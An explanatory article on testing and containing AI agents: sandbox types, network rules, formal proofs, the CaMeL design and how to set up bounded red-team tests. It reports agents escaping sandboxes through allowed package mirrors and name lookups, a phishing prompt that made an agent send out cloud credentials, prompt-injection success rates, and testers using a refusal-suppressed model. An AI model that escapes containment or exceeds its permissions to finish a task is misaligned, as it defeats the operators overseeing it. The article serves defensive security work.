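# Testing whether AI agents are contained: adversarial red-teaming of pipeline safeguards

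## What it means to contain an AI agent

Containing an AI agent means limiting what it can reach and change while it works. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes a step, software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or a person steps in. Companies use agents to write code, sort email and operate business software. Many run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Programmers have confined untrusted programs for decades, but agents add new difficulties because they can search their surroundings for weaknesses without a human attacker directing them, and they may follow instructions in anything they read.

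*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, which supplies the model's instructions and guardrails; the tools, such as an email account; and the environment in which the agent runs. It adds that an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine even a well-trained model. Testing the model alone therefore shows little about whether an agent is contained. Containment has to cover the whole agentic pipeline: the model, harness, tools, credentials, network, logs and the people who approve actions.

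### One action, from email to effect

A purchasing department might use an agent that reads suppliers' emails, runs code in a container to compare the quoted prices with past orders, and writes a table for a clerk. A container is a common kind of sandbox that isolates a group of processes but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. This one is allowed to reach only one network address, an internal package mirror, which is a company server that keeps copies of public software libraries so that other machines don't have to download them from the internet. The harness, the model and the mailbox tool run outside the container.

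Although the department is invented, the design is ordinary. OpenAI describes a similar research environment in its August 2026 technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI-sharing platform. The environment had isolated containers, a separately controlled network boundary and internal mirrors in place of public package registries.

Suppose a supplier sends a spreadsheet in an unusual format. The mailbox tool fetches the message, and the harness adds its text to the model's context, which is the material the model works from. A filter can scan the text at this point. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, two of its products route tool calls through proxies that can inspect what a tool returns before it enters the context.

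The model then outputs a request to install a library that can open the file. At this point the request is only text, and the safeguards are the model's training and its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions.

Next the harness checks the request against its permission rules and runs it, refuses it or asks a person. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts piled up. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, but the drop in attention makes asking a person a weaker safeguard. Anthropic has since let a second model make many of these decisions. This classifier stops roughly 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

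An approved command runs in the container, which isolates it from the host's files and from other containers but not from anything inside its own. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security*, a vendor's guide for developers, advises them to assume that the code uses every file, credential and connection it can reach there. Cloudflare therefore recommends keeping credentials outside the container and adding them to a request only after it has left.

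The install command now opens a connection to the mirror. A network rule outside the container checks the destination and allows the connection, but would drop one to anywhere else. The mirror returns the library, the code opens the spreadsheet, and the output goes back into the model's context for the next turn.

The logs record all this, which helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't stop anything as it happens. They can also be misleading. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

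### Safeguards in the model and around it

Training and the system prompt are model-level safeguards because they depend on the model's own behaviour. The container, the network rule and the permission check are structural safeguards because something outside the model enforces them.

Anthropic argues against relying on the model for containment because models are probabilistic, so model-level measures change what an agent tends to do without limiting what it can do. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that tests resistance to hidden instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, which a hostile supplier could make by email.

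The research literature makes the same division. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and separated what a model can be persuaded to do from what happens once its decision reaches the operating system. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and that hijacking a model achieves nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action regardless of intent. The second claim holds only for actions that the system's rules prohibit, and many harmful actions look exactly like permitted ones.

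Some safeguards sit outside the agent's model but still rely on judgment that can fail. Anthropic's approval classifier is itself a model, and about 17% of overeager actions get past it. A tired human approver has much the same weakness. A network rule, by contrast, treats the same request the same way every time, which makes it far easier to test. The rule can still be wrong, because a bad entry in a list of permitted addresses will let the agent reach that address every time.

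### The hijacked agent and the overreaching agent

Containment has to guard against two threats. One is an outsider who takes control of the agent through what it reads, usually by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in that material to make the agent act for someone other than its user. In the purchasing department, anyone who knows the email address can send text to the model without a password or access to the company's systems. An attacker might send a spreadsheet containing a few lines that instruct the agent to collect competitors' prices and send them out.

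The text can also arrive through a user the agent has good reason to obey. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher phished a colleague into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address. The exercise tested only one prompt, so this is not a general failure rate, but the reason for the failure applies to other cases. Model-level defences depend on the user's intent, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic could have stopped the attack.

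The other threat is that an agent may go beyond its bounds simply to finish its task, even with no outsider involved. Suppose the supplier's spreadsheet links to a price list on the web, which the agent can't open from inside its container. One agent reports the problem and stops, while another looks for a way around the restriction. OpenAI names impossible tasks among the causes of its 2026 incident.

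In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested how often Claude models would take an open route out of a sandbox. At Anthropic, they gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful to the task outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the test used more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, with texts that tempted the model to leave but never permitted it to. Four recent models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two earlier models.

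Anthropic cautions that these rates do not estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, and the tests left out the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The models also often suspected they were being tested; Anthropic detected this suspicion in 67% of scenarios with Sonnet 5.5. Still, the recent models looked for ways out often enough that a designer should plan for it. One model-level measure, a system prompt that described the sandbox and set six rules, cut escape attempts by between 68% and 96%, Infobae reports.

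A scanner on incoming mail may catch an attempt to hijack the agent, but when the agent overreaches on its own, there is no malicious message to catch. The same container and network rule have to stop both threats, and in both cases much of the skill used to break them comes from the model. A boundary that stops only clumsy attempts therefore becomes less effective each time the operator installs a better model, even if the boundary's settings stay the same.

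Anthropic's third category of risk is users who, through malice or carelessness, direct the agent to do harm. At the containment boundary, this resembles a hijacking by an attacker who already has the user's privileges.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The underlying question dates from *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, in which Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and prevent it from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He treated confinement as a constraint that a system imposes on a running program, so the constraint has to work for any program, including one that tries to escape.

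Total isolation, in which a program calls no other program, is sufficient to confine it. Lampson called this rule impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined as well.

For the purchasing agent, the rule applies to the package mirror. The agent's code calls the mirror, which can probably reach the internet because it has to get its packages from somewhere. The company must therefore either confine the mirror too or trust it to resist whatever the agent sends. Many designs rely on that trust without anyone documenting it.

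Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, into which it can encode extra information.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. His example is a program that varies its load on the machine so that another program can observe the changes.

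A trustworthy system must list every channel and block each one, but he thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

Lampson was concerned with leaks, and took it as broadly known how to stop a program from reading or altering data without authorisation. That assumption is in question again for AI agents, because an agent may be able to find and exploit flaws in the mechanism meant to stop it.

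### The parts of a containment claim

If nobody can list every channel, nobody can fully check an unqualified claim that an agent "is contained". A containment claim means that a given agent cannot reach given things under given conditions. To be testable, it must specify a boundary, an attacker, a set of conditions and a time period.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) states most of these. Its benchmark measures whether a model can break out of a container.

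- The boundary is the one between container and host, and crossing it means reading a particular file on the host.
- The attacker is an agent that can already run commands inside the container, usually with administrator rights. It knows that escape is the goal but not which weakness is present.
- The conditions include no monitoring and no time pressure beyond a limit on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Attacks through hardware side effects, escapes from the virtual machine around the container and persuasion of human operators are all out of scope.

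Starting the attacker inside the container matches how agents work. Marchand and colleagues note that the operator grants the agent code execution by design, so the open question is whether the agent can get out.

The same benchmark shows why a containment claim should state the period it covers. In the first round of tests, no model solved any task at the two hardest of five difficulty levels. Within two months of publication, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had saturated the public version. The newer models also had a budget of 100 million tokens per run instead of 2.5 million, so the change reflects the larger budget as well as better models. A claim based on the first round would have needed a new test within weeks. Systems also change, and OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap, so establishing a security guarantee once is not enough.

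For the purchasing agent, a claim with all four parts might state that code in the container cannot exchange data with any machine outside the company. The claim holds against a supplier who knows the design and can send 200 emails, and against the agent itself when its task is impossible. It applies to the current model, harness and mirror configuration, and it lapses after 90 days or when any of those changes. The numbers are arbitrary, but writing them down allows other people to disagree with them.

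A claim that an agent is contained can refer to intended or demonstrated containment. Intended containment is the set of limits that the designers meant to impose. Demonstrated containment is the set of limits that held when a stated attacker tried to break them. A sandbox that nobody has attacked may be sound, but it has no demonstrated containment. Intended limits can fail even without an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models caused three incidents of unauthorised access when a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet.

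### Taking apart "it has no internet access"

An operator might say of the purchasing agent that it has no internet access. The sentence sounds like a fact about one cable or one setting. For this pipeline it amounts to at least five statements, each of which a single observation could refute:

1. Code in the container, even with administrator rights there, cannot open a connection to any machine except the mirror. A connection that arrives at a test server elsewhere refutes this.
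2. Name lookups from the container, the queries that turn a name into a network address, never travel beyond the company's own servers. A query that shows up at an outside name server refutes this.
3. The mirror hands out approved packages and never fetches an address of the agent's choosing. A request from the mirror to an address that the testers picked refutes this.
4. Nothing the agent writes to the mirror stays there for a machine with internet access to read. A test message that turns up on such a machine refutes this.
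5. The mailbox tool, which runs outside the container, can read messages but cannot send or forward them. One message in an outside inbox refutes this.

An operator who checks only the first statement can confirm it and still be wrong about whether the agent can reach the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to go online, but the agent then got out through the package mirror. The second statement also needs checking. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that used the name-lookup system to reach a remote chatbot.

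The third, fourth and fifth statements follow from a lesson Anthropic drew from a flaw in its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. The agent's network rule permitted traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work, but that service also accepted file uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted destinations as a filter, and now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the destination offers. If the purchasing agent is allowed to reach the mirror, it is therefore allowed to use anything the mirror can do.

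Even if all five statements hold, the agent may still be able to learn about its surroundings. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes and asked it to learn what it could about its deployment. The institute had blocked all outside network access except for internal proxies to language models. The agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure. A company that wants to keep such information from its agent has to make that a separate claim and test it.

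## What a design can guarantee, and what it assumes

### The case for structural safeguards

One reason to use structural safeguards is that an attack is more likely to succeed when it is repeated, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 showed. If each independent attempt on a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on prompt injection in coding work. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so many of them probably failed for the same reasons. A container with no network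 route blocks network access however many times an attack is repeated.

Database programmers once faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where text typed by a user becomes part of a command to the database. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the solution was parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text goes in, rather than better recognition of malicious text. Nobody can do quite the same inside a language model, because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. Any separation therefore has to happen outside the model.

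Testing can't supply the missing guarantee either. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel reporting to the US Air Force discussed "tiger teams", which test computer systems by trying to break into them. No known team had failed, but the panel argued that a failure would leave the system's security unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who is on the team. A claim that a sandbox will withstand untried attacks must therefore rest on how the sandbox works.

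### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. The panel worried most about a user with a legitimate account who writes a program to attack the controls from inside. An AI agent that runs code is in roughly the same position as that user.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted actions in the cells. In the purchasing agent's matrix, the row for code in the container would have "read" under past orders, "connect" under the package mirror and nothing under the mail server.

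Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be always invoked. If some programs bypass the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

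The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell mainframe of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to perform input or output the program had to call the supervisor, part of the operating system. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. The supervisor was in effect an extension of the user it was working for, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not itself count as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse, and penetration teams had already broken it.

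The purchasing agent's network rule does fairly well by the same standard. Every connection out of the container has to pass it, and code in the container can't edit it. The rule is only a few lines long, but the software that enforces it is enormous, so the design meets the size requirement only if that software isn't counted.

Anderson's panel also thought that existing machines could support a reasonably secure query system, provided that users could only send queries and not write programs. An agent with a few fixed tools resembles that system. An operator who lets the agent run arbitrary code, as the purchasing department does, takes on the harder problem, which the panel judged the systems of its time unable to solve.

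### What the agent's code shares with its host

UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: which tools a model can use, whether it can escape to the host system, and what it can reach over the network. Containers, user-space kernels and micro virtual machines differ mainly on the host axis.

To open a file or a network connection, an ordinary program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. In a container, the host's kernel handles those calls. Filters can block some of them, but gVisor, an open-source sandbox project, describes a program in a container as one system call away from compromising the host. Filters also need to be tailored to each program, and one that suits most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed. It is hard to tailor a filter to an agent that installs whatever library its task requires.

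gVisor is itself a user-space kernel. It places a program called the Sentry between the agent's code and the host, and the Sentry reimplements the Linux system calls in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. If code in the sandbox requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel receives no call. Some requests do lead the Sentry to make a host call, but it never passes the original one through, and it can make only a restricted set. To break out, gVisor argues, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

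A micro virtual machine, or microVM, gives the agent's code its own complete kernel, behind a boundary that the processor enforces. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, simulates a few devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a microVM system that Amazon Web Services built to run customers' short-lived programs. The system's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU, a common general-purpose alternative, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work*. The smaller size brings the monitor closer to Anderson's third requirement, although it still depends on virtualisation code in the host's kernel.

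| Type of isolation | What handles the code's system calls | What the code still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, apart from the calls that filters block, and the hardware |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A separate program that reimplements Linux | The host calls which that program makes, and the hardware |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | A guest kernel inside the virtual machine | The virtualisation layer, the monitor and the hardware |

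*Blending containers and virtual machines*, a study of gVisor and Firecracker, places such platforms on a spectrum by how much they move out of the host's kernel and into an isolated guest. gVisor's *Security Model* argues against treating that spectrum as a ranking of safety, on the grounds that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it, and that code which simulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. gVisor's developers have an interest in that argument because they offer an alternative to virtual machines. But gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, so the disagreement is mostly about details of how the platforms are built.

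Code inside any of these boundaries still shares a processor with other code, so it can try to infer secrets from the side effects of computation, such as timing. gVisor relies on the host and the hardware to defend against these side channels. Its documentation gives the example of a processor flaw that could let one virtual machine read the data of another running on the same core, even though both were working normally.

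### What a formal proof covers

For the strongest possible assurance, Anderson called for a two-stage proof. The first stage is to prove that an abstract model is secure, meaning that its checking mechanism resists tampering and is always invoked. The second is to show that the real system corresponds to the model.

The best-known attempt to do this for a working kernel is seL4. It is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions in the privileged core and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers published a proof that the kernel's C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, behaves as its specification requires. A proof assistant, software that checks each logical step, verified the proof. Later proofs covered isolation. Under a suitable configuration, one component can't change or read another's data unless it holds a capability, an unforgeable token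 that grants a particular kind of access to a particular object.

This is much stronger than a long run of failed attacks, because it covers every input to the modelled system, including inputs that no tester would think of. It also rests on assumptions:

- Hardware: the processor and memory behave as the model describes, and devices can't write directly into memory that they have no right to change. A faulty chip falls outside the proof.
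- Configuration: the system starts with the right capabilities in the right places. If an engineer gives the agent's compartment a capability to the mail server, the kernel will enforce that mistake perfectly.
- Side channels: the isolation proofs don't rule out leaks through timing, such as one component measuring how another's work affects a shared cache.

The proofs also apply only to particular processors and kernel builds. Anderson's panel listed similar limits for its own approach, which assumed correct user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

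For an AI agent, the configuration assumption is probably the most troublesome. Agents' tools are generally built for Linux, so an operator would have to run a whole Linux system inside one seL4 compartment. The proof could then support a claim that this compartment can't alter another. It couldn't establish that the package mirror the compartment is allowed to connect to is safe, because the specification doesn't cover that.

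### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

Isolation limits what the agent's code can reach, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing a tool it needs, such as the one that sends the clerk a price table. Narisetty and colleagues compare defences against this misuse to Biba's integrity model from the 1970s. In that model, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to the data's level and may no longer change anything above it. If this rule were applied strictly, the purchasing agent could take no consequential action after opening a supplier's email, which would make it nearly useless.

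CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by splitting the agent. It builds on an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison that used two models with different levels of trust. Suppose the clerk asks for the prices in a supplier's latest quote and wants them in an email to a manager:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's message, extracts the prices and sends them to the manager.
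2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and contains no model, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When a line requires someone to make sense of the message, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns only the values requested, such as a list of prices.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. A total computed from the supplier's prices and the company's past orders carries the restrictions of both.
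5. Before any tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might forbid sending past orders to an address that came out of a supplier's email.

The control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order, thus comes from the clerk's request. An instruction hidden in the supplier's message can distort a price but can't add a line to the program. It can affect which steps run only where the planning model has already written a branch that depends on the message.

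CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot create new tool calls or carry labelled data past the policy, provided that the interpreter is correct, the labels are right and the policy forbids the right things. It can't ensure that the prices are true. It also leaves some side channels open, as the CaMeL paper demonstrates. For example, if a program contacts an outside service only when a private figure exceeds some threshold, an observer of that service can infer that the figure is above the threshold without receiving the figure itself.

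The labels are also reliable only if the user's request can be trusted. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that a user may paste untrusted text into the request, which makes the labels wrong. The attack in Anthropic's phishing exercise worked this way: a colleague launched the attacker's prompt. CaMeL's planning model would have treated that prompt as the user's own request, and only a policy against sending credentials out could have stopped the program it wrote.

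Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. These figures come from one model, OpenAI's o3, and a fixed set of attacks, so they are better evidence of how the design affects task completion and token use than of how well it resists an attacker who studies it.

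Losing seven points may be acceptable for a purchasing department whose tasks follow a pattern. A coding agent would probably lose more, because its next step often depends on the contents of an error message. An operator also has to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by the security vendor Sophos, calls such designs promising but reports that no mainstream agent harness had adopted them.

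Lighter designs are easier to install. Progent checks each tool call against a list of privileges and can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent, but it tracks less about where data came from. A language model can also write Progent's policy, which Narisetty and colleagues think makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the mechanism.

### Where the running system departs from the design

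A proof or design argument applies to a system as it was described. The system that operators run may differ from that description, because someone configured it and other people have since updated it.

A configuration error can be as ordinary as using the wrong command. gVisor's command for quickly trying out its sandbox gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's entire file system by default. The documentation explains this and recommends another method for security tests. An engineer who skipped that paragraph could truthfully report that the agent runs in gVisor, even though the agent can read every file on the machine.

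Errors in the rules are harder to see. Some harnesses use a denylist, a list of commands the agent may not run, even though many commands can produce the same effect. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, of which 69.0% to 98.6% could be circumvented, depending on the kind of bypass. Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers relies on the policy author being honest, and that none addresses mistakes in the policy.

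A configuration that was right at first can become unsafe later. Permissions granted for one subtask can remain valid after it ends. Rashidi calls this problem lingering authority, and one of the surveyed designs addresses it with tokens that expire. Suppliers' software updates are another risk. Anderson's panel worried about manufacturers who maintained operating systems outside the Air Force's control, because any update could introduce a hidden way round the checks. The panel wanted each system built from an approved model to be certified separately.

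The enforcing software can also contain flaws. Rashidi used official records to confirm four vulnerabilities, all of them patched. One was in runc, a program that starts containers, and let a specially made container reach the host's files. Another let Claude Code run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Claude Code had a permission check, but it came too late, so in Anderson's terms it was not always invoked. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for newly found vulnerabilities, participants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only persuaded a model to produce forbidden text, so entrants had to cross a security boundary in the product.

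### What an allowed service can reach

Even when the settings are correct and there are no known flaws, an agent can reach further than its designers intended through a service it has permission to use, as the file uploads in Claude Cowork showed. The purchasing agent's network rule has the same limitation as the Honeywell's memory check. The rule covers the connection from the container to the package mirror but not what the mirror does next.

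The pipeline can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one component to another wherever the first can cause the second to act. The network rule limits the arrows that leave the container, but what the agent can affect depends on whole paths. For example, if the container can make the mirror fetch a file, and the mirror can connect to the internet, then the container can cause a connection to the internet. A list of permitted destinations covers only the first step of each path.

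Whether a path is dangerous depends on what each component lets the previous one control. A package mirror that serves copies from a fixed collection gives the agent no control over where the mirror connects. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request gives the agent some control, and one that fetches any address gives it almost complete control. All three would appear as the same entry in the network rule. OpenAI's agents left their research environment through an allowed package service of this kind.

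Operators can limit the agent's paths to the outside in three ways. They can fill the package mirror on a schedule from a separate machine, so that no request from the agent triggers an outside connection. They can put a proxy in front of the mirror that checks the content of each request as well as its destination. Or they can remove the network and supply the libraries in advance, which makes the agent less flexible but leaves no network service to misuse.

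If the mirror has to stay, Lampson's transitivity rule requires the company to confine it or trust it. Under Anderson's demanding standard, a trusted mirror should itself be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. The military networks of 1972 fell well short of this. Their computers accepted one another's messages on what the panel called the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure.

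The problem also applies to services outside the company. A microVM may keep the agent away from the host's files, but it does not protect a cloud database if the agent has a password that lets it delete the database. Similarly, according to gVisor's documentation, an attacker does not need to escape the sandbox if an exploitable service on the host is reachable over the network. The documentation cautions that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

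### Scoring sandboxes from 0 to 4

With so many layers involved, the word "sandboxed" gives a buyer little information. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, proposed a common way to describe what a product enforces. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer receives a strength score:

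| Score | Kind of enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Full network access |
| 1 | Cooperative: the agent's code can ignore it | A proxy setting that programs may disregard |
| 2 | Software outside the code's control, which the operator can reconfigure | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session | An irreversible filter on system calls |
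| 4 | Structural: the thing to protect is absent from the sandbox, or hardware enforces the boundary | No network device, or a microVM |

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how fine the control is, from an on-off switch up to rules that examine the content of each request. The cloud service E2B, for example, scores 4 for compute isolation because it uses Firecracker, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets stored in its environment. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security. The taxonomy is useful for asking a vendor better questions, because a label such as "runs in a microVM" would hide that weakness.

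The scores nevertheless describe designs. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, tells assessors to identify the mechanism at each layer and look up its score in a table. Two products with the same mechanism will usually get the same score, even if one has an unpatched flaw. Assessors score a feature as it works when switched on, even if most customers leave it off, and note the default separately. The guide labels assessments based on documents and source code as preliminary and cautions against treating a preliminary score card as a security audit. It describes scores of 3 and above as architectural claims that ideally need hands-on verification.

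Most of the published scores have not been verified this way. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, writes that nearly every entry rests on documentation. He tried to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from but mostly couldn't, because the public accounts left out too much. He rated its network layer a probable 2 and saw the breach as the kind of failure to expect at that score. That explanation seems doubtful. Under the guide, an inspecting proxy's score rises from 2 to 3 when the kernel forces traffic through it, but a flaw in the proxy's own software would help an agent just as much at either score.

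The purchasing agent's safeguards could score well even if the claim that they contain it is false. The taxonomy counts data theft as "addressed" if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The department could plausibly earn a 2 for files, a 3 for a network filter outside the container and a 4 for credentials that never enter it. But data can still leave the company if the mirror fetches any address the agent supplies.

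The project also provides a probe, a program that runs inside a sandbox and checks which restrictions are present. It can detect a wrong setting, such as a direct connection that bypasses a proxy, and can show when a configuration has changed since the last run. But it may misclassify some virtual machines as unprotected systems, and it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* describes the probe's checks as deliberately harmless, with network tests that connect only to well-known public addresses. In the purchasing agent's container, those connections would fail and the network layer would pass, even though the probe hadn't tested whether the mirror could be made to fetch something it shouldn't.

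## How a bounded adversarial test is set up

A probe can confirm that a network rule is in place, but finding out whether the rule will stop someone who is trying to get past it requires an attack. In a bounded adversarial test, the operator authorises people or models to try to break a safeguard, and fixes the target, attacker, level of effort and stopping rules in advance.

Most of the procedure comes from penetration testing, the friendly attacks carried out by what Anderson's panel called tiger teams. In *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, Weissman (1995) explains the flaw hypothesis method, which he first published in the 1970s. Testers study the system and list suspected flaws, check whether each one is real, look for others with the same cause, and recommend repairs. Unlike ordinary testing, which checks that a system meets its specification, penetration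 testing looks for things the system can do that nobody specified, so testers have to start from guesses. They confirm or rule out most of these guesses on paper.

NIST, the US standards agency, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting in its 2008 guide, SP 800-115. Most of the decisions that make a test bounded belong in the planning phase.

### A claim that a test can refute

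The organisers first split the containment claim into statements that a single observation could refute, such as "it has no internet access". They then have to make sure the test would capture each observation. For example, to find out whether the mirror ever contacts an address the agent chose, they need a machine at such an address to record any contact.

Weissman treats the security policy as critical evidence because it defines success. A flaw is a failure of the policy or of its enforcement, so a purchasing department without a written policy would have to write one before testing. Otherwise nobody could say whether an agent that sends an order number to a supplier has caused a breach or done its job.

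The claim should also identify the safeguard under test. If a mail filter removes a malicious message, the attack never reaches the network rule behind it, so the result is evidence only about the filter.

### The attacker's access, knowledge and budget

NIST distinguishes outsider tests, in which the team starts with little more than a list of addresses, from insider tests, in which it starts with some access and related information. The purchasing agent needs both, because a supplier can send email from outside and code in the container is already inside. Weissman similarly distinguishes closed-box tests, in which the team can only act on the system from outside, from open-box tests, in which it can place its own code inside. He recommends open-box tests for general-purpose systems, which include a container where an agent can run any program. At least one attacker should therefore start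 with administrator rights in the container.

If the same people run both the insider and outsider tests, the outsider test should come first. Otherwise, the team would bring inside information to a test meant to represent someone who lacks it (Radack, 2008, *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a summary of NIST's guide).

For the insider test, it makes sense to give the testers the design documents and configuration files, because real attackers may have months to work out what a test team has to learn in days. However, the result then shows little about how hard the flaws are to discover. Marchand and colleagues addressed this in their container benchmark by running some tests twice, once with a hint that revealed the weakness and once without.

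The choice of tools matters because many products for "AI red-teaming" only attack the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined a widely used open-source toolkit from Microsoft that sends hostile prompts to a model, adapts them over several turns and scores the replies. PyRIT doesn't run agents or their tools, and any roles or permissions in its tests are simulated. A department that used only PyRIT would learn how its model responds to pressure but wouldn't test its network rule.

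The budget covers working hours for human testers, and attempts and tokens for a model. Weissman thought four people working for up to six months was best for testing a high-security operating system, since productivity falls after that. Testing a purchasing agent hardly justifies two person-years, but the report should still state the team's budget. Marchand and colleagues warn that failing to find a successful attack at one token budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability.

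### Taking refusals and filters out of play

Suppose a tester tells the agent to send past orders to an outside address, and the model refuses, so no connection reaches the network rule. After a hundred such refusals, the rule would have no recorded failures even if it blocked nothing.

Roy Belio of the software company Red Hat ran into this problem in May 2026, when he tested the safeguards around an OpenClaw agent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, so he switched to an "abliterated" model, a copy of an open model altered to suppress refusals. Engineers make one by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find the pattern associated with refusing, then changing the model's weights to suppress that pattern. The altered model followed every prompt, and when a command failed, it looked for another way.

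Refusals can also be hard to see in the scores. In the first round of Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92.3% of its failed runs, often after accepting the task. Anyone who read only the success rate might think the container had resisted attacks that the model had abandoned.

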